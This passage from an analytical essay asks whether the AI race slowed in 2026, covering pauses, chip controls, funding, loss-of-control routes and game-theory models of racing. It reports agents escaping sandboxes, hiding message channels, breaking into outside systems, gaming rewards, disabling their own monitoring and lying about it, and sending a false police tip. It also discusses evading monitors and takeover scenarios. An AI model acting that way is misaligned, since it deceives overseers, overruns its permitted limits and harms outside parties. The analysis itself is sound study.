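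OpenAI's example weakens the excuse that no company can stop alone. It stopped for several weeks in total, and in mid-November Artificial Analysis still ranked its newest model second in the world. Anthropic's model was first, which fits Anthropic's own argument that a lone pause mostly changes who is in front. But one ranking can't show that the pauses caused the order. A company can probably stop for a few weeks without falling far behind, but stopping for a year would be much riskier.

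The pauses also had a narrower aim than the slowdown Harari wants. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training. This is close to what Jensen Huang recommends after an accident. It gives engineers time to secure a laboratory, but hardly any time for a parliament or a school system to adapt to the models the laboratory produces.

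OpenAI expects to pause again. On 28 September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went a little further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could slow development repeatedly if someone were willing to reject the documents. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those the nuclear industry uses, an aspiration.

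If "slowing down" includes temporary pauses, then, Harari's claim was wrong, and the evidence against it was public before October.

### A model that is worse at hacking

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it on 23 October. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

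Companies often promise to be careful but seldom give up measurable ability. Moonshot did, and its model failed twice as many of the test's problems as it otherwise would have. The model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous ability but didn't come close to stopping it.

The restriction may not last, either. Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 4 November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can now train it further on the material Moonshot left out. Leaving material out is still a stronger protection than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who wants to restore the ability has to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove the refusals.

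Moonshot's caution doesn't seem to have weakened its model much in other areas. Sebastian Raschka wrote in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's model led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. If a developer can give up some hacking ability and still lead the open-weight models, others have less excuse for not trying.

OpenAI, one of the strongest developers, is deliberately improving the ability that Moonshot held back. Its *Safety* page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief advantage and should get powerful AI now, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. That argument is reasonable for a company that keeps its models on its own servers and can choose its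 customers. It works much less well for Moonshot, which can't take a published model back.

Moonshot is therefore a modest counterexample to Harari's claim, though he may have spoken before its release. It is also Chinese, which suggests that restraint in this race can come from outside America.

### Brakes from Washington

The American government had already shown that it could abruptly restrict a frontier model. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, the German broadcaster DW reported, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

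The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The order had lasted 18 days and restricted the use of finished models, not the training of new ones. A longer order would probably have slowed training too, because it would have kept foreign researchers from using the company's best tools and cut off the revenue that pays for computing. By the end of September, President Trump was telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

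Washington has been much more willing to slow China. Chinese developers can't freely buy the best Nvidia chips, so some have trained their models in data centres abroad. *AI喊減速，鈔票卻踩油門* (陳祈安, 2026), an interview published in Taiwan on 14 October, quotes the technology expert 吳金榮 on how they use such centres in Malaysia and Singapore. A rule that took effect on 19 November targets this arrangement. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

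Reports of delays came a week later. Moonshot usually waits six months between major releases, but expects to wait 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027.

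The new rule can't be the whole explanation. A model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect on the 19th, so something else had probably delayed it already. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also attributes the delays to OpenAI and Anthropic making *distillation* harder. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The forecasts of longer delays come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete loss of access that had not happened by late November.

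It is also unclear how far the rule would change China's position. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warns in its headline that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. But 陳祈安's article already gave an estimate of six to nine months for America's lead in October, before the rule existed. The two figures may measure the lead differently, so they don't show that the rule will fail, but they suggest that the headline describes a fairly small change.

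In the long run, China could make up the loss with its own chips. 吳金榮 mentions Huang's prediction that China will have advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, of its own by 2030. That leaves several years in which American restrictions could matter a good deal, unless smugglers and new intermediaries undo them.

Outsiders are probably slowing some of the competitors, but mostly those who are behind. The chip rule doesn't limit what American companies can train. It could make a slower race possible if American developers used their longer lead to work on safety, but Trump said he wanted to keep the lead.

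### The rate of progress

The releases of October and November gave little sign that the autumn's promises had changed the overall pace. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October, nine points above the model it replaced. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked above Astra. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These releases all came within about ten weeks of Amodei's call for slower progress.

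Frequent releases don't prove fast progress, because a company can divide the same improvement into four small releases instead of two large ones. Companies also finish much of the work on a model before they release it, so some of these releases reflect decisions from the spring or summer. A slowdown that began in September might not be visible until 2027. But METR's measurements also suggest no slowdown. The doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months by November, although one could have expected OpenAI's pauses to lengthen it slightly.

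The two pauses in August and September lasted about 25 days in total. If they delayed everything at OpenAI by that long, its best model's time horizon would be about 15 per cent shorter than it would otherwise have been, at METR's November rate. The actual effect could be larger, because the largest run stayed on hold for longer, or smaller, because much other research continued. Either way, it would be hard to detect in METR's data, and the delay affected only one company.

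Some safeguards slow a company permanently. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. A company that cared only about speed would not accept such a large increase. But if OpenAI's supply of computing power grew at the same rate as global sales of AI chips, it would make up the 20 per cent in about ten weeks.

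Slower growth in the computing power of new AI chips is the best evidence that anything in the race has slowed. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months.

This slower growth doesn't show restraint. It began before most of the events that made developers ask for a slower race, and an industry this large can't easily keep multiplying its purchases by six every year. More importantly, computing power is still growing. Sales in one quarter of mid-2026 were about two and a half times those of a year earlier. Developers have also learned to get more out of each chip, which helps explain how AI could improve faster while the growth of its hardware slowed.

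Epoch's data end in mid-2026, too early to show any effect of the pauses, the new chip rule or the fall in AI shares. They mostly describe the race as it was when Harari spoke. On that evidence he was right about the rate of progress, and nothing from the following two months is a good reason to change that conclusion. Frontier models were improving at least as fast as before, even though one of the leading companies had stopped twice.

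### Money

Anthropic's chief executive asked everyone to slow down, but the company has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It disclosed the figure in a securities filing of 2 November, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter.

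Harari could not have known the total in early October, but the trend was clear. 吳金榮 mentioned contracts worth about $100 billion with Amazon and $30 billion with Microsoft. He expected Anthropic to wait a little longer before releasing stronger models, but he was certain that data centre construction would continue. He also thought that other companies would carry on if Anthropic slowed down, and that China would not slow down either.

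The contracts make it harder to slow down. A company that owes this much has to increase its revenue enormously, and better models are the obvious way to do it. If it delayed a model for a year, it would still have to pay for the computers. The spending doesn't make Amodei a hypocrite, though, because he didn't ask for a halt, and a company can use the same chips to serve customers, test safeguards or train the next model.

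Investors may force AI companies to slow down. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), and AI shares fell again on 4 December. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

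吳金榮 guessed in October that work had started on perhaps only 40 or 50 per cent of planned American data centres, partly because residents feared higher electricity bills. He also predicted that a Democratic Congress would demand stricter limits on data centres' carbon emissions, which would slow AI somewhat. Altman said on 30 September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could give confident assurances about the safety of its models. OpenAI therefore can't raise money from that sale for now, so a safety concern may also restrict its spending.

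It is unconfirmed whether the fall in share prices has changed any leading developer's spending plans. Anthropic disclosed its commitments three days before the Nasdaq's worst fall in November, so its figure can't reflect investors' reaction. Such contracts often run for years, and a developer that loses investors' confidence will usually cancel or shrink its next data centre before abandoning a half-built one. Any effect on the models would come after that.

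Even a crash might not slow AI for long. 陳祈安's article cites the American railways and the optical fibre of the internet boom, which investors overbuilt and later generations used. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, many of the companies that had laid the fibre went bankrupt, but internet traffic through their cables kept growing. By cutting funding, investors could slow every American developer at once without the developers having to trust one another. But they would do so to avoid losses, and a company short of money might cut safety research before it cut spending on its next model.

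## How could humans lose control?

Harari told the summit that the AI race could end with humanity losing control of the world. People who share that fear have two different routes in mind. On the *abrupt route*, capable AI agents pursue goals their developers did not intend, and nobody stops them in time. On the *gradual route*, people and institutions hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. The incidents of 2026 are mostly evidence about the abrupt route, but Harari mainly describes the gradual one.

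### The abrupt route

Several things have to happen for humans to lose control abruptly:

1. A developer trains an agent that can carry out long plans and is good at something dangerous, such as hacking.
2. Training gives the agent a goal that the developer didn't intend, as in Tang's example of the AI that cares only about its exam score.
3. The developer doesn't notice, or notices and uses the agent anyway.
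4. The agent gets access to the internet, money or other people's computers.
5. It does enormous harm, or puts itself out of reach, before anyone can respond.

Even a mundane unintended goal could lead an AI system to seek power, though nobody trained it to, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power and no interruptions. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*.

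All five steps have to happen, so the whole sequence is much less likely than any one of them. If each step had a 50 per cent chance once the previous ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. But developers run agents millions of times, and a more capable agent is harder to catch, more tempting to connect to other systems and harder to stop. The agent would also have to outdo defenders who have their own AI, and a single agent slightly better than the rest probably couldn't outdo them.

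### Less time to react

Recursive self-improvement would make the abrupt route more dangerous by leaving people less time between models. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, with four months of research and a two-month training run that nobody can shorten. Suppose also that each model doubles the speed of the research for the next one. Successive models would then take 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 months. An outside team that needed three months to examine each model would finish each of the first two by the time the next one arrived, but would fall behind from the third.

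In this example, the training run keeps the gap from ever falling below two months. If AI could speed up everything, including the training, the remaining gaps would shrink towards zero. Much of the disagreement about recursive self-improvement is therefore about how much of the work will always need slow experiments and scarce chips.

People would also understand less of the research as it sped up. If AI both designs a new model and checks the design, a fault in the older system could pass into the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July, considers whether a misaligned model could undermine safety research or tamper with the data used to train its successors.

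Some of this has begun. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin pointed out that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is less useful if people recognise the crossing months later.

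Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, fears that AI progress could go from "merely fast to uncontrollable" if companies succeed in building superintelligence. This is a former insider's forecast, but he left because he thinks the companies are taking too much risk, and colleagues who disagree are more likely to have stayed.

### What AI agents did in 2026

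OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but agents had started getting around the company's restrictions in May. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's research environment found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July. While responding, they cleared the agents' improvised message board without knowing it existed, and by 8 July the agents had made another one.

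Muncaster reports that a separate investigation by METR found that 1,206 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and that more than 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents accessed some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI identified four kinds of misalignment: gaming the reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from one another. The last is particularly worrying because one agent's bad idea could spread to hundreds of others.

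An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public files. The site held aggregate figures on health spending, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information. Coker puts the break-in in June, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese dated it to 18 July. Australians learned of it only in late September.

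On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, all from training or evaluation. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* says that models tried to conceal mistakes, made up data and acted without permission. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) mentions an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". A model trained on human writing can produce rebellious language without having any lasting wish to rebel, so its actions are better evidence than its words.

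A month later the company disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. The four incidents brought the published total to 19. The total can't show whether misbehaviour is becoming more common, because OpenAI had only just started disclosing such cases systematically. A low total wouldn't show that a developer's AI behaves well either, because the developer may not publish its incidents.

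In four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had connected them to the real internet. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude did the second stage of this search, so the result partly depends on Claude having reported its own models' behaviour accurately.

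Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, describes further actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked it as spam and complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

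The known harm from these incidents was small, and none of them came close to a loss of control over the world. But in several cases the developers took weeks or months to find out what their agents had done. People can prevent an abrupt loss of control only if they notice the problem in time to intervene, and in 2026 they often noticed only when they went back through the records.

### Faults, goals and malice

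It is reasonable to call these ordinary engineering faults. Huang would treat them that way, and so would the security specialist Cris Thomas, whom Muncaster quotes. Thomas points out that people, not the AI, designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and decided to carry on after the warning signs. If that view is right, the remedy is better isolation and more careful staff.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic once made a similar case to Congress, writing that a misconfiguration explained its incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later walked this back. Its more considered view, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), is that the incidents involved a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models showed motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

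A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes the engineering explanation harder to accept on its own. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ordinary customers should not expect the same rate, because both the institute's test and Anthropic's own ran without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its released models.

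Better security would have prevented most of the incidents of 2026, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did. They would still have tried the same things given the chance, and a stronger agent might find chances that its developer had not thought to remove.

Contrary to another common objection, a machine can turn against people without being conscious or malicious, just as a virus can close every school in a country without intending to. The psychiatrist 夏一新 argues that there is a problem of control as soon as a system can act in ways its designers didn't expect and people can't reliably predict, prevent or stop what it does, even if it has no feelings, sense of self or thought of rebellion. He also says that the Hugging Face break-in doesn't prove that AI is conscious, that it meant to escape or that it is already out of control.

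An agent that breaks rules only to finish a task will usually stop when the task is over, while a malicious agent with a lasting goal might hide and wait. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents are both consistent with an agent trying too hard to finish a task. Neither developer has shown that its agents were carrying out a long-term plan against humans.

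### Why the risk was low

Anthropic's August risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous edition had rated it "very low". Anthropic's reasoning depends heavily on the claim that Claude is unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get around monitoring without leaving evidence. Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there isn't any if this claim is true, but very weak evidence if it is false.

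METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

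Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Their reason for calling the risk low matters more than the rating, because a model that is safe because it is well aligned may stay safe as it improves, while one that is safe only because it isn't good enough at causing trouble becomes less safe with every improvement. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would have become about two and a half times as long between 15 July, the date the risk report covers, and early December. A longer time horizon isn't the same as an ability to escape control, but the reassurance was already out of date because it relied on what models could do in July.

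The incidents also don't show how much more dangerous a stronger model would be. It might understand its developers' intentions better and misbehave less, but it might also be better at recognising a test and behaving well until the test is over. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly as it gets larger. A well-aligned model and a badly aligned one that knows it is being watched would produce the same test results. Running more of the same tests won't tell them apart, but translating a model's internal activity into text may eventually help.

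There is decent evidence that the models of mid-2026 sometimes broke rules to complete tasks, and that they could not take control from humans. There is hardly any evidence about whether a much more capable model would try to take control. OpenAI concluded from its own cases that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to a statement reported by Hürriyet Daily News.

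### The gradual route

Humans could also lose control without any agent breaking a rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how this might happen. They argue that governments and economies serve people's interests, however imperfectly, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that governments and companies need people to do the work and pay taxes.

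For example, someone in a rich country can buy a coffee whenever she likes. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew it for her because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI could do her work more cheaply, there would be much less economic reason to provide her with coffee or anything else.

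The process would go roughly like this:

1. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every kind of work, including management.
2. Companies that hand work and decisions to AI beat companies that insist on human oversight.
3. Less money goes to workers, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits rather than from wages.
4. Companies use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their position by voting.
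5. People may still have their votes and formal rights, but they can't use them to change what happens.

People might lose influence over the economy without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on investments or state payments. It might look like an economic boom for years. In what they call *absolute* disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI uses these resources more profitably.

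This route requires AI to replace people across almost the whole economy, competition to put anyone who resists at a disadvantage, and governments to fail to coordinate a response. Unlike the abrupt route, it doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or a deceptive agent. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

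The most doubtful step in the argument is that people who lose their work will also lose power. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet in many democracies they are among the most influential voters. Oil states are a better comparison, because a government that lives on oil money needs its citizens' taxes less. Many such governments are autocratic, which supports the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens economically, but this is untested, because every country so far has still needed its people's labour.

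*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption. Tens of millions of unemployed voters might elect a government that taxed AI heavily or banned it from some jobs, and companies would find it harder to sell their products once layoffs had left most of their customers without work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that by then the companies would have more influence over the election than the unemployed. Whether they would depends on how quickly the change happens, and a very fast change might provoke more resistance than a slow one.

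Harari's warning is mostly about the gradual route. In his finance example, the president stays in office and nobody seizes power. But he describes the abrupt route when he compares AI to mercenaries who turn on their employer, and his ten-year forecast fits that route better, since a gradual handover has no single day on which control ends. He also differs from Kulveit and colleagues about the cause. Harari thinks people lose control because they can't understand what AI is doing, but under the economic argument, people could understand it perfectly and still be unable to afford to stop using it.

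### How much people have already handed over

Gradual loss of control is much harder to measure than break-ins. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people had delegated only "some small amount" of economic choices to automated systems, such as those for trading, logistics and product recommendations, but they gave no figure. It is unconfirmed how many decisions banks, armies and government departments have handed over since then, or how often staff overrule what an AI recommends.

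In finance, the share of loans or investments that a bank approves without anyone being able to explain the decision would be a better measure of lost control than the share of stock trading done by computer programs. Programs have done much of that trading for years, but most follow rules and limits that people set, so many are tools by Harari's coffee-machine test. In war, the thirty-second checks that Harari described would mean that analysts approve targets more than they choose them, but a few conversations aren't enough to establish how common such checks are.

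From 2016, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt automatically compared welfare payments with averaged income data and sent people demands for money they often didn't owe. The government wrongly pursued more than 400,000 people before abandoning the method in late 2019. The program did simple arithmetic and was far less capable than any current AI, so the harm came from removing the officials who used to check the debts. Australians regained control of these decisions through courts, journalists and campaigners, but it took more than three years.

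The most direct figure is about work at an AI company. If Claude leads about a quarter of development tasks at Anthropic, people there have delegated a good deal of everyday judgement. The meaning of "leads" is crucial, because an employee can lead a project that a manager can still cancel.

### Switching it off

The most natural objection to both routes is that people can switch AI off, and this is largely true of the models of 2026. They run in data centres that need electricity and belong to companies with legal addresses. A frontier model also needs so many specialised chips that it would be hard to find somewhere to run a stolen copy. OpenAI has paused training, which shows that a developer can stop its own work.

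But people have to know there is a reason to switch an AI off, and an off switch is much less useful if the AI can affect the monitoring that would tell them. OpenAI staff responded to an incident without knowing how the agents were communicating, and the agents were communicating again within three days. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

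Humans could also lose control if AI agents act faster than people can investigate. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The software had no intelligence, and nobody at the firm wanted to leave it running, but they needed time to work out what was wrong. Agents that fast would create the same problem on a larger scale, and recursive self-improvement would make it worse.

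No one can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public, because thousands of people may be running it on their own computers, in countries with different laws. For now, the strongest models' weights are not public, which helps, but the open models are only some months behind.

On the gradual route, people could still switch the AI off, but doing so would cause harm. A hospital could turn off the AI that manages its beds, drugs and staff rotas, but if the people who used to do that work had left years earlier, patients might die. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how small disruptions can weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. The two routes could combine in this way, because a misbehaving agent that would be a nuisance in 2026 could cause a disaster in a country where people no longer knew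 how to manage without AI.

Hospitals test their emergency generators so that they don't find out during a power cut that the generators don't work. A bank or ministry could similarly turn off its AI for a day each year to see what its staff can still do. If managers decide that the test is too dangerous, they have probably handed over more control than they realised.

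## Could rivals slow down together?

A race can be bad for everyone in it even if each racer behaves sensibly. Judging whether the AI race is close to madness therefore requires knowing what the racers believe about the danger and about each other. A simple game-theory model helps separate these two kinds of belief.

### A race between two players

Two players, who could be companies or countries, each choose whether to race or slow down without knowing what the other will do. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If either races, there is also a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that reduces each player's payoff by L. The numbers are arbitrary, but the reasoning works for any numbers in the same order.

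On average, the catastrophe costs each player 0.2L whenever at least one of them races. A player can therefore expect the following:

| What happens | Ignoring catastrophe | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The player races, the rival slows down | 5 | 4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| The player slows down, the rival races | 1 | 0 | −1.4 | −3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | −0.4 | −2 |

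If the rival races, the player always gets 1 more by racing too, since the danger exists either way. If the rival slows down, the player gets 5 − 0.2L by racing and 3 by slowing down, so racing is better when L is below 10.

When L is below 10, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. With L at 5, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Trust wouldn't help, because a player certain that the rival would slow down could race and get 4 instead of 3.

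Above 10, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, named after a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. If both slow down, neither gains by racing, but if both race, neither gains by slowing down alone. The best choice depends on q, the chance that the rival slows down:

- Slowing down gives 3q + (1 − q)(1 − 0.2L).
- Racing gives q(5 − 0.2L) + (1 − q)(2 − 0.2L).

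The first minus the second is q(0.2L − 1) − 1, so slowing down is worthwhile if q is at least 1/(0.2L − 1). The players need less trust when the catastrophe is worse, with the minimum falling from about 71 per cent when L is 12 to about 33 per cent when L is 20.

### Two kinds of trust

Racing can be the rational choice even for someone who is frightened of AI. If L is 20 and the rival has a one-in-four chance of slowing down, a player can expect −1.25 from racing and −1.5 from slowing down, so racing is slightly less bad. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks AI executives are in roughly this position. According to Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, he believes each of them wants to disarm but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

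*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis answering "I think so" at Davos in January when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that. One would expect these answers in a stag hunt, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also give them, because it gains if its rival believes it and slows down.

The other half of Harari's trust paradox is the developers' trust in their own AI. Suppose the true chance that a player's AI causes the catastrophe is 20 per cent, but each player believes the chance for its own AI is only 5 per cent. Each would then race against a rival that had slowed down whenever L was below 40, rather than only when L was below 10. For every L between 10 and 40, this confidence turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and the players would race even if they trusted each other completely.

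So the developers' two beliefs are dangerous together, even if they are consistent. Rebuilding trust between people, as Harari hopes to do, would not be enough unless developers also became less sure of their own AI. The directors of the AI Security Institute gave them a reason to be less sure in a letter of 29 November, writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The lack of such methods makes it hard to defend putting the risk at 5 per cent rather than 20, though it doesn't establish either figure.

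### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer separately had a 20 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, two would have a 36 per cent chance. Slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, as long as L was above 10. A lot of the case for racing therefore depends on the claim that the danger will come anyway. That may be true for a developer far behind the leader, but it is much less convincing when the leader says it.

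L also covers only what the players lose. A company can lose no more than everything it has, but a catastrophe could kill millions of people outside the company. L could easily be below 10 for the company while the loss to everyone else is far above 10, which is a good reason for governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

Real races have more than two developers, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious one may determine the outcome. If each of four developers has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 66 per cent. If a single developer could spoil the agreement by racing, that chance would be too low when L is 12.

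Finally, real players can slow down by degrees and respond to each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that races helps cause the behaviour it fears. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, riskier development. They made unsafe choices partly because of their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just their own appetite for risk. But the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, unlike the risk from AI.

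Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out what happens when two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which racing would bring on a disaster:

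- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer stable, but pacing is.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The last case has no equivalent in the simple game, where racing is always a stable outcome. It arises because the leader sets the level of danger, so it can reduce the danger somewhat by slowing down alone until its rival catches up. In one example from the middle range, a leader that tries this and then resumes racing loses only about 1.5 per cent of its expected profit, so it still prefers to race, but only slightly.

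Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because it reduces what a firm gains by racing ahead. That strengthens Harari's case for spending more on safety, since the money could help rivals cooperate as well as make their AI safer.

### When information makes a race worse

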